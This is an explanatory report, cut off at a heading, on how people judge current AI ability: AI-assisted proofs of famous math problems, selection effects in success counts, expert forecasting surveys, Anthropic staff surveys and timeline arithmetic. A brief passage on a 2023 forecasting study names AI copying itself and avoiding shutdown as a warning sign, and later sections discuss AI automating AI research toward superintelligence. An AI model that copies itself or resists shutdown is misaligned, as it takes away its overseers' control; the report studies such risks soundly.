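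The certificate covers the proof but not how Alpöge and Claude found it. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account. Alpöge was trying to combine two ideas that worked together in a simpler setting, and guided Claude to the matching situation in the real problem. Claude then supplied a series of ideas that left Alpöge in awe, and Alpöge says it "far outpaced me near the finish line". Alpöge's timeline runs from 6 October, when OpenAI announced a related result, to 16 November. Alpöge has not disclosed how much computing the work took, as the blog Grey Enlightenment (2026) points out in a post arguing that a $200-a-month subscription would not have been enough. The existence claim is therefore that an expert in number theory, with Anthropic's internal models and an unknown amount of computing, could prove the hypothesis in about six weeks,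 though an amateur with a subscription might get nowhere.

More is public about the computing behind OpenAI's September result. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof, also in Lean, that the equations of fluid motion can break down in finite time. An internal system produced the proof. It used about 10,000 agents over 88 hours, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026). If every agent ran the whole time, they ran for a total of 880,000 hours, or about 100 years.

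*Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics' Biggest Problems?* (Awan, 2026) covers the dispute over how much credit humans deserve for the proof. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) credits AI in its headline and "mathematicians at OpenAI" in its summary. If Buckmaster is right, the result is still strong evidence that agents can turn a promising approach into a complete proof, but weaker evidence that they can find the approach.

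The less famous results that OpenAI published on 6 October are good evidence of what AI can do with little help. They cover 372 open problems, and most came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to Dent (2026) in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average computing per result at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Subscribers can buy ChatGPT Pro, but the model that produced the results was unreleased.

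A sceptic may suspect that AI companies publicise whichever famous problems turn out to be easy for AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of AI, argues in a post that Mowshowitz quotes that this can't explain the Riemann proof, because people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as the warning sign to watch for. This is a good answer about the choice of problem, but it leaves open how many attempts failed first, and Claude had failed at least once, in August.

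### Counting the attempts

In summer 2026 OpenAI announced that it had solved ten problems for less than $2,000 each. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, noted that OpenAI had not said how many problems it spent $2,000 on and failed to solve. An expert made the same complaint in Science Media Centre Spain's *OpenAI announces the results of ten mathematical research problems*. A comment at Understanding AI guessed that OpenAI had solved at most 1% to 5% of the problems it tried. If that is right, and each failed attempt also cost about $2,000, OpenAI spent at least $40,000 to $200,000 per solution.

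OpenAI did give the number of attempts for the October results, about 4,000 (The Express Tribune, *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems*, 2026). Counting all 372 problems in the release as successes gives a success rate of about 9%. But Leech, Fraser and Grietzer note in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that OpenAI claimed full solutions for only 63% of the problems and special cases for another 27%. Counting only full solutions lowers the rate to about 6%. Three proofs had been withdrawn by 10 October and 14 others had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics. They estimate the computing cost at very roughly $100 to $1,000 per result. If each failed attempt cost the same, the total including failures was about $1,100 to $11,000 per result.

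Looking at the same 4,000 attempts, one reader can call the October release the greatest day in the history of mathematics and another can say that the model failed more than nine times out of ten. The success rate depends heavily on which problems the company picks. Leech and colleagues mention that OpenAI had reported 45% in an earlier announcement, but a drop from 45% to 9% is not evidence about the model unless the problems were equally hard.

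To prevent this kind of selection, outsiders can choose the problems and developers can report every attempt. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes a small example of this from February, when the company ran an internal model on all ten problems in a challenge posed by mathematicians.

Another approach is to start from a list of problems instead of a list of successes. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four, so the recent annual rate is about 16 times the record. Some solutions came from AI alone and others from people with heavy AI assistance.

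The count is much better evidence than a list of successes because it includes the 68 problems that are still open and compares AI's record with what mathematicians managed before. djbinder also used it to test the common suspicion that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples, which may need a long search but little theory. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results and a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues found a similar share, 21%, in OpenAI's October release, though the two counts may overlap.

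The count can't show how likely AI is to solve a particular problem, because it leaves out failed attempts and their cost. AI companies also put enormous resources into famous problems, so the same systems might do better or worse on the ordinary problems that most mathematicians spend their time on. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* makes a similar distinction. It calls AI's earlier results an "existence proof" that AI can make highly significant contributions to mathematics, but leaves several questions open, partly because some results matter much more than others.

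### What a strange mistake implies

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, argues in her essay *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, June 2026) that AI systems make errors no person would make, and that these errors have not gone away as the systems have improved. A model may answer a question perfectly and then struggle with the same question in different words, or write a confident summary of a book that doesn't exist. This mixture of excellent results and surprising failures at similar tasks is usually called "jagged intelligence."

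One of Mitchell's examples is a school problem about a boy who picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, but a solver who takes the remark about size as a hint to subtract five gets 185. In 2025, researchers at Apple found that every model they tested did substantially worse on problems with such irrelevant remarks. This is much better evidence than a screenshot, because the researchers changed one thing and counted the results. But it applies only to the models they tested, so someone would have to repeat the experiment to learn whether today's best models still make this mistake.

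Counting also shows how common errors are. Willison gave a model 169 arithmetic problems of various sizes, and it got 167 right. The two errors were not on the largest numbers, and Willison was confident that a second run would give different results. A post showing only one of the two errors would suggest that the model can't do arithmetic, when it had failed on about 1% of the problems.

If a person gets an easy sum wrong, we have some reason to doubt their advanced mathematics. Mitchell argues that skill at one task predicts skill at similar tasks less well in AI than in people. So the kiwi mistake is weak evidence that a model can't prove a theorem, and the Riemann proof gives us little reason to expect a model to read a delivery schedule correctly.

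Small errors add up over many unchecked steps, as in the Tower of Hanoi. At an error rate of two in 169, a calculation with 100 steps would come out right only about 30% of the time. A calculator removes the problem, and with an automatic checker each slip only requires another try. Claude could contribute to a proof of 17 million lines without being infallible because Lean rejects any step that doesn't follow, but a tax adviser who uses the same model has no such checker.

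A failure at a very hard task can also go out of date quickly. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (10 August 2026) described one such failure. A staff member had asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. It failed, but on a related problem it raised the known minimum proportion of zeros that obey the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%. Anthropic did not expect the techniques to lead to a full proof. The mathematician James Maynard, quoted by TechSpot, saw "no pathway for any of these approaches" to the hypothesis itself. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* reported that the problem was no closer to a solution.

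Alpöge released the proof 102 days later. Maynard may still have been right about the August techniques, since Alpöge describes the November proof as a descendant of an older argument for a related problem. But the many people who took Claude's failure as a sign that AI was years away from a proof were wrong. Mowshowitz notes that a public forecasting site still put the date around 2035 just before the announcement.

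### Why honest users have such different experiences

Two people who describe their experience with ChatGPT may not have used the same system. In April 2026 Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who helped found OpenAI, wrote about a growing gap in understanding of AI between two groups of people. The first group had tried a free version of ChatGPT the year before and still judged AI by the mistakes it made. The second paid for the strongest agents and used them professionally in fields like programming and mathematics. In his example, quoted in Willison (2026), OpenAI's free voice mode fumbles very simple questions while its best coding agent can spend an hour restructuring an entire code base.

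Willison adds that the voice mode runs on a much older and weaker model, with a stated knowledge cutoff of April 2024. Few users would guess this, since people naturally assume that the AI they can speak with is the company's best. Someone who speaks with ChatGPT and concludes that AI is unimpressive has reported the experience accurately but has tested a model about two years old.

Karpathy was judging from social media posts, which have the selection problems described above, but some data on access is available. Axios' *Haves, have-nots and know-nots* (2026) reported in July that ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users and more than 50 million paying subscribers, or only about one subscriber for every 18 users. Nearly half of American adults use AI chatbots, most commonly to look up information, and only a small fraction of subscribers use coding agents. Even those subscribers don't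 have the strongest systems, because Anthropic restricts its Mythos model to a small number of trusted organisations and the models behind the autumn's mathematics results were internal.

When someone last made a serious attempt to use AI matters as much as which subscription they had. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, as METR found, a person who gave up on coding agents in March 2026 was using models with about a sixth of the time horizon of December's best models.

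People who pay for the newest model can still have different experiences, because progress has been uneven across fields. Karpathy argued that search, writing and advice had improved much less than programming. Code is easier to check, which makes it easier to train models on, and business customers pay well for it. A novelist and a programmer with the same subscription could therefore disagree about whether AI had changed much in a year.

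The tools and permissions an AI system has also vary. The Learning Agency's *The Gap Between AI's Advanced Capabilities And Everyday Use* (2026) gives the example of collecting lesson materials from school, library and museum websites. Many of these sites block automated visitors, so a chatbot may fail at this simple task unless it has official access to the data. A teacher who sees the failure can't easily tell whether the model lacked the skill or just the access. By contrast, the agents that make headlines usually have a specific goal, many tools and little supervision.

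The user's skill also affects the quality of the answers. In the British trial of medical advice described earlier, people often left out symptoms that the model needed. An expert knows what to mention, recognises a bad answer and asks again, and so ends up with more good answers from the same model. These differences between users tend to go together. A professional programmer is more likely than a casual user to have a paid plan, a good scaffold, recent experience and work that AI does well, so comparing their impressions can't show which of these factors matters most.

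### What users notice before testers do

Personal experience can reveal faults that tests don't measure. A Lean checker confirms that a proof is valid but not that anyone can learn from it. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof would run to about 60,000 pages and that Alpöge released no explanation in ordinary language. In August Alpöge had published a nearly 100-page paper, written with Claude, on a famous question about the six-dimensional sphere. The geometer Mohammed Abouzaid told Quanta Magazine that it was "so poorly written" that readers would have trouble with it. A mathematician who wanted to understand either result would mark it down for being hard to follow, but a benchmark that counted correct proofs would give both full marks.

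Experts can also recognise strengths that a score leaves out. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collected mathematicians' first responses to OpenAI's October release. Roman Sauer recognised a favourite trick in the solutions to two seemingly unrelated problems. The trick replaces a geometric space with an object from another branch of mathematics. Sauer knew it came from published papers, having written one of them, but was stunned by where the model had used it and called the solutions "deeply creative".

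These reactions appeared within two days of the release, while djbinder's count came almost two months later. Someone usually has to notice a new ability or a new kind of mistake before anyone can design a test for it, so people who dismiss all anecdotes learn about changes late.

Experience is a much less reliable guide to how often something happens or how much it helps. Developers in METR's first trial, for example, felt faster while working more slowly. A user can get a better estimate by writing down 20 typical tasks before giving any to a model, then counting every result. If the model succeeds at 15, its true success rate on such tasks is probably between 51% and 91%. This range is wide, but it applies to the user's own work, tools and standards, which a published benchmark can only approximate.

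## Surveys of what experts believe AI can already do

A survey about future AI can still show that people are wrong about current AI. Researchers ask experts when AI will first do a certain task, then test whether a model can do it now. If the median answer is 2031 and a model already succeeds, at least half of the experts have underestimated today's AI.

A forecast that is merely too late is harder to interpret. Suppose an expert believes that models are at level a and improve by r each year. The expert will expect them to reach level x after

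(x − a)/r

years. The answer can be too late because the expert underestimates a or because the expert underestimates r. If models have already reached x, however, the true wait is zero whatever r is, so the expert must be wrong about how good models are or how hard the task is.

### A match with virologists

In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute published *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments. One question was when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on a test of working out what had gone wrong in laboratory experiments. According to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*, 57 virologists helped develop the test's 322 multiple-choice questions.

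The median respondent expected that no AI model would match a group of top virologists on the test until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio ran the test and found that OpenAI's o3 model already matched such a group in April 2025.

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* says in its abstract that models had "already crossed" the threshold. But according to the institute's post, some of the capabilities the survey asked about arrived in the months after the experts answered, so models may have been just short of the threshold when they did. Even so, an expert who knew models were that close would hardly have expected them to take more than five years to cross it. Respondents also had to guess how well the best virologists would score, so some may have misjudged the virologists even if they were right about AI.

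The mistake affected the experts' risk estimates. The median expert put the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, or at 1.5% if AI matched the virologists. An expert who thought AI would take years to match them might have been using an estimate that was, by their own reasoning, five times too low. But answering multiple-choice questions is different from working in a laboratory, so an expert who learned of the result could also decide that the test had been a poor warning sign.

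### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The institute also regularly surveys a fixed group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which began in summer 2025. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) had answers from 63 computer scientists, 57 people in industry, 60 economists, 97 researchers at policy think tanks, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.

The table compares some of the panel's forecasts with what happened. It draws on two Forecasting Research Institute posts, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* and *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The last row comes from Todd's *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026).

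| Question | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark (asked November–December 2025) | Experts: 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed |
| Longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 (asked April–May 2026) | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3 | 3 hours 6 minutes by 8 May 2026 |
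| Share of work tasks done with AI help by the end of 2025 | About 4% | 5.7% |

The programming result looks like five years of progress in a few weeks, but it is based on only 15 problems. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the four best earlier models had each solved one problem, for a total of three different problems, while GPT-5.2 solved five (33%). Luck could explain part of the jump. Still, Todd puts the best score at the end of 2025 at 53%, so the experts' forecast was much too low even if GPT-5.2's score was lucky.

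The time-horizon forecast was too low mainly because it implied too slow a growth rate. The institute told panelists that the record was 1.5 hours. Their forecast of 3.4 hours by the end of the year would require horizons to double about every seven months, which was METR's original estimate from 2025. The tenfold annual growth that METR's data had shown since January would have led to about 7.5 hours. The 1.5-hour figure was also going out of date. Anthropic had published test results for Claude Mythos Preview in April, and METR added the model to its chart, at just over three hours, while the survey was still open.

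Scorecards like Todd's tend to overcount underestimates when they are published before the forecasts' deadlines. A forecast of 3.4 hours by December can be proved too low in May, but it can't be proved too high until December. Forecasts whose deadlines have passed are a fairer test. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 people. Its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored the 38 questions settled by mid-2025. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall. Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

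Respondents to an online survey by the group AI Digest, however, were about right on most benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. They underestimated AI companies' revenue, as the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* notes. People who choose to fill in such a survey probably follow AI more closely than most economists or virologists do.

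Forecasts about mathematics were less accurate. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, which Todd cites, the median guess for when AI would solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published its agents' computer-checked proof for one of those, the Navier–Stokes problem. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), LEAP's experts did better, giving a median 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or help substantially, by 2040. Few of them can have expected a solution within about a year, though an early solution doesn't refute a 60% chance.

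### How experts, superforecasters and the public differ

In spring 2026 the median expert expected a model to reach an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030. The median superforecaster said 2028, and the median member of the public said 2037. The experts' median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours. Going from 3.4 hours to eight takes about 1.2 doublings, so the experts' two forecasts together imply that each doubling would take more than two years. Medians for two questions can come from different people, but the experts seem to have expected the trend to slow sharply.

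The newest survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), ran from 19 May to 10 June. The median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, compared with 62% for the median expert and 35% for the median member of the public. A few weeks earlier, 70% of superforecasters, 58% of experts and 42% of the public had predicted that AI's overall impact on the United States over 20 years would be positive. The public expected both less harm of this kind and less benefit, probably because it expected AI to have smaller effects.

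The panel also forecast when most of its members would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. AGI here means a commercial system that outperforms 90% of professionals on nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance of such agreement before 2100 and, if it happens, a median date of 2050. Superforecasters said 2047. Because these dates depend partly on what other panelists will believe, someone who expects colleagues to be slow to recognise AGI would give a later date than for AGI itself.

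People can easily misread such questions. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its launch report after a reader found an error involving the framing of another question, according to the discussion under the institute's *Introducing LEAP*. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected that the institute had called superforecasters "bullish" about AI's forecasting ability when the full report was more nuanced. A question's exact wording can also determine whether a forecast comes true. The median expert gave a 25% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028. Two days after the survey closed, the US government cut off foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, but this didn't count because the models had already been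 released.

### Asking staff who use the same model

Anthropic has asked its own staff whether a model could replace an entry-level researcher, and it reports their answers in system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks. The participants can all use the same unreleased model, so their answers show how much people disagree when they have similar access.

Anthropic surveyed 16 people about Claude Opus 4.6. The main question was whether the model could stand in for a junior researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its scaffold and tools. Five people did not at first choose "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different standard, or had become more pessimistic on reflection. It wrote that none of the 16 believed the model met the standard. METR's *Review of “Risks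 from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found this inaccurate, because one of the five had never answered the question directly.

METR had several other complaints. The lowest answer option covered everything from 0% to just under 50%, so even if everyone had chosen it, the survey could not have shown that the risk was small. Staff read in the survey's opening lines that Anthropic would use it to rule a dangerous capability in or out, and one heading referred to abilities "we don't expect to see". Anthropic also questioned only people whose answers implied higher risk. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed them hard, but it saw only summaries of the conversations.

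Anthropic surveyed 18 people about Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. One thought the model could already replace a junior researcher, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its scaffold. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it followed up with those five people, but it did not do so this time.

Before any follow-up, the figures were five of 16 (31%) for Opus 4.6 and five of 18 (28%) for Mythos Preview, so the share did not rise. The published results go from none of 16 to five of 18 because the first figure was taken after a follow-up and the second survey had none. The share stayed about the same even though Mythos Preview beat Opus 4.6 on all six research tasks for which Anthropic compared them with the standard scaffold. Staff may have started to expect more of a junior researcher as models improved, or the similarity may be chance, since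 both surveys were small.

Anthropic staff who used Mythos Preview estimated, on average, that it made them about four times as productive, but individual estimates varied widely. In the first weeks, some claimed that the model had independently made major research contributions. Anthropic investigated and found that the contributions were real but smaller than staff had thought, or different in kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic acknowledges that it focused on positive claims, so it may have missed cases in which staff underestimated the model.

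### Sceptical and concerned forecasters

Discussion might reduce disagreement among people with similar access. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tested this with 22 people who disagreed strongly about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse) by 2100. It published the study in 2024 as "Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk". The question was about catastrophe rather than when AI would reach some level of ability, and the study predates current systems by more than three years.

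*Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* (Jhrosenberg, AvitalM and colleagues, 2024) describes a project involving 11 sceptics and 11 concerned participants. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts on AI or related subjects. The concerned participants were all such experts, recommended by staff at the study's funder, Open Philanthropy, or by people in the effective altruism movement. Over eight weeks, the two groups read, argued online and held video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

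The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The discussion contributed little to even this small convergence. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had started to pay more attention to AI risk after GPT-4's release. Both groups could summarise the other side's arguments well, so misunderstanding was not the main reason they still disagreed.

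Participants also looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would bring the groups closer together. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could do dangerous things such as copy itself and avoid shutdown. On average, the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points, or by about 5%.

The figure is an average over possible answers, and a particular answer could change someone's mind much more. The researchers give the example of a concerned person at 25% who sees a 20% chance of an event that would lower the estimate to 6.2%. Without the event, the estimate would rise to 29.7%, because the average has to equal today's belief:

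0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

The same rule holds for a sceptic. So if both people think the event equally likely, and the concerned person stays the more worried one, the average gap after the answer is the same as before. A question can narrow the gap on average only if the two give the event different probabilities. A narrowing of 5% for one of the best questions means that the groups mostly expected similar things by 2030, or that they read little into those events. The groups did not disagree strongly about progress in many AI capabilities. Both also thought it very likely that AI would outperform people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 (90% for sceptics and 88% for the concerned group), but the sceptics' median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, while the concerned group's was 2045.

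### Why beliefs differ

A person's field explains less of the disagreement than one might expect. Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reported few differences between computer scientists, economists, people in industry and policy researchers, although disagreement among individual experts accounted for about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts. The virology result is similar, since biologists knew the subject of the test and still made a large error about AI.

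LEAP's experts expect much slower progress than the leaders of AI companies, who gain financially from optimism and so might be suspected of bias. But Todd found that those leaders were only slightly too optimistic over 18 months, while most people without such an interest were too pessimistic. The leaders' better record may come from seeing unreleased models, and their financial interest could still have raised their forecasts a little.

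None of these surveys compared people who had recently used strong models with similar people who had not. Recent use plausibly changes beliefs, and differences in tools clearly affect what people see. But differences in access can't fully explain the disagreement, since Anthropic's staff disagreed about a model they could all use. METR especially doubted that people can judge the best possible performance of a model they have spent little time with, so some of the staff's disagreement may have come from how much each person had used it.

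The evidence that prior commitments contribute to disagreement is stronger, though most of it concerns risk. The sceptics in the 2023 study believed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The concerned group started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of others. Eight weeks of argument hardly changed either group's views. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, a later survey about a laboratory trial, found that the accuracy of people's predictions about the trial made little difference to their views on biological risk.

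People do change their views when the evidence is about AI's progress and they have time to absorb it. LEAP asked twice, nine months apart, how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale where electricity is an 8. Superforecasters' ratings rose by 0.39 points, experts' by 0.20 and the public's by 0.07. The superforecasters had started lower than the experts and closed about half the gap, even though superforecasters had underestimated AI the most in the 2022 tournament.

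## How far disagreement about the present explains disagreement about timelines

A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level, such as matching the best human experts in every field. In November 2026, people who follow AI closely gave dates ranging from 2027 to 2040 for such levels. Each date depends on how good AI is now, how fast it is improving, how good it has to become, and what could slow down or speed up its progress.

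Estimates of how fast AI is improving also depend partly on judgments of what it can do now. Forecasters make these estimates by comparing today's models with earlier ones, so someone who overrates today's models but not the earlier ones will also overestimate the pace.

### The arithmetic of a date

If time horizons double every D months, a present horizon H0 grows to H0 × 2^(T/D) after T months. Setting this equal to the needed horizon H* and solving for T gives

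T = D × log2(H*/H0)

Someone who thinks the present horizon is k times shorter, or the needed horizon k times longer, will expect AI to reach H* later by D × log2(k). The table shows this delay for several values of k, at METR's doubling time of 3.6 months and at a much longer one.

| Factor in dispute (k) | Delay if D is 3.6 months | Delay if D is 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3 (possible error in METR's human times) | 4 months | 14 months |
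| 33 (Naam's gap between tests and daily work, matched models) | 18 months | 5 years |
| 99 (asking for 99% success instead of 50%, if b = 1) | 2 years | 6.6 years |
| 177 (Naam's largest gap) | 27 months | 7.5 years |
| 1,000 | 3 years | 10 years |

The delays in the middle column are surprisingly short. A reader who accepts Naam's full factor of 33, and changes nothing else, should expect AI to reach any given level only a year and a half later than someone who trusts the benchmarks would.

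Disagreement about the pace of progress matters more than disagreement about the present. Suppose two people agree that AI needs a horizon 1,000 times as long as today's. If today's horizon is 27 hours, that means a job of about 13 working years. If one person expects horizons to double every 3.6 months and the other every 12 months, the first expects to wait three years and the second ten.

People can disagree in this way even when they use the same records. In the fit to OpenAI's figures described earlier, the 50% horizon in daily work doubled about every five months, while the 80% horizon grew by only a quarter in seven months, a rate that would double it about every 22 months. Someone who extends the 50% trend will expect a thousandfold increase in just over four years, while someone who extends the 80% trend will expect it to take about 18 years. The 80% estimate is shaky, but more data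 about existing agents would be enough to improve it.

*METR Time Horizons* argued early in 2026 that, given such a fast pace, at least one of three things must be true: AI will max out METR's and Epoch AI's benchmarks without becoming generally capable, the pace will soon slow down, or AGI will arrive in the late 2020s. Its best guess was a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, because companies could not keep increasing one kind of training so quickly. METR's November estimate doesn't yet show a slowdown.

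### Where the formula fails

The formula assumes that D stays constant. Companies may run out of money for ever larger computers, which would lengthen D, or AI may speed up AI research, which would shorten it. If each doubling takes r times as long as the one before, n doublings take

T = D × (1 − r^n)/(1 − r)

Ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold increase, take 36 months at a constant 3.6 months each. They take 23 months if each doubling is 10% shorter than the last, and 57 months if each is 10% longer. With the 10% shortening, an unlimited number of doublings would fit into 36 months, so the needed level, H*, would hardly affect the date. Unlimited doublings can't literally happen, but the calculation explains why people who expect strong feedback care little about the exact size of H*. Cotra warns that if the acceleration METR found at Anthropic compounds, a naive extrapolation gives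 superintelligence, meaning AI far better than any person, within a year.

Nobody knows H* either. The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group best known for *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent in 2027. One of its milestones is the automated coder, an AI that the leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it is unclear which time horizon corresponds to this milestone, or whether any finite one does. They now prefer to extrapolate uplift, which is how much AI speeds up engineers. If AI makes engineers 1.5 times as fast, they take the extra 0.5 and estimate how often it doubles. This avoids guessing H*, but estimates of uplift often rely on people's reports of their own speed, which have been inaccurate before.

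Guesses about the needed level can be far off. *METR Time Horizons* guessed that models would need horizons of about six months, or 1,000 working hours, to speed up research inside AI companies about twofold. It expected models to reach that level in early 2028 if the fast pace lasted through 2027. But METR's assessment implies that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic about 1.7-fold by October 2026, when the horizons METR had measured for public models reached 27 hours. Anthropic's internal models may have had longer horizons, but the guess was probably still many times too high. An error by a factor of 37 in H* shifts the forecast date by about 19 months, as much as Naam's whole disagreement about the present level does.

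The formula also doesn't distinguish between kinds of work. It gives the date when a capable system exists, which may be long before that system changes hospitals or schools.

### The AI Futures Project's dates

The AI Futures Project explains its revisions in enough detail to compare them with the formula. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. He cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, partly because new models had stayed on the fast trend. He also lowered the 80% horizon needed from three years to one, because he found Claude Opus 4.6 so impressive.

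The record 80% horizon at that time was about 1.5 hours. Counting a working year as 2,000 hours, the old numbers give a wait of 5.5 years and the new ones 3.5. About 18 months of the two-year difference come from the change in pace and six months from the change in the level needed. Kokotajlo's dates are earlier than the formula's, mainly because the group's model includes AI speeding up its own development. But his median moved by a similar amount, about a year and a half, and both changes came from evidence about models that already existed.

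In the group's latest update, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote on 10 November that all of them now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. At that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given such a researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The forecasters also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

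The biggest reason was METR's report on Anthropic, from which the group also derived the 1.7-fold speed-up. In August, the chance of so large an effect by November was less than 4% even in the group's most aggressive model. So a new estimate of the present changed the forecast, but only its pace and path. The group learned that AI was already speeding up AI research, which it had expected to happen later.

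This makes the forecast sensitive to one uncertain number. METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up of only 1.3 times, which would put AI's contribution at about 1.2 and remove most of the surprise. The group also tried simpler methods, such as extrapolating the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated, and got dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The dates agree fairly well, but several depend on the same recent acceleration at one company.

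Progress can also look slow or fast depending on the measure. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that AI had advanced at about 65% of the pace in their *AI 2027* scenario, and raised the figure to about 75% in July. But the 1.7-fold speed-up is about five months ahead of that scenario. *AI 2027* could therefore seem too aggressive to someone who follows benchmark scores and company revenue, but too cautious to someone who follows AI's effect on AI research.

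### Patel and the lesson of mathematics

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel changed his position faster than most. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he writes that earlier in the year he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By 13 November, he expected AI to equal the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

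The change came largely from mathematics. Patel recalls that models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 and had solved a Millennium Prize problem by autumn 2026. This is evidence of how capable models are and how fast they are improving, but only in mathematics. To date superintelligence from it, Patel also needs a claim about the path there, namely that AI research resembles the parts of mathematics in which AI does well.

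Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find new fields of mathematics. Patel answers that this weakness would hold AI back less in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians want to understand their subject, and settling conjectures gives them only part of that. AI companies mainly want training methods that work, whether or not anyone understands why. An AI that patiently combines known ideas and tests the results could therefore be more valuable to OpenAI than to a mathematics department. Patel also cites the AI researcher Sholto Douglas, who says people could have invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, two years earlier.

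A reader who uses AI at work every day objected that "this is not what I am seeing at all." In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) conceded that the models still lack basic abilities to learn, which makes them less productive, and that it would be naive to think GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work. Patel and the reader may therefore disagree less about current AI than the comment suggests. The reader takes the failures in ordinary jobs as a reason to expect slow progress, while Patel thinks AI can take over AI research first and then overcome those failures.

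### Erdil and the chance of an explosion

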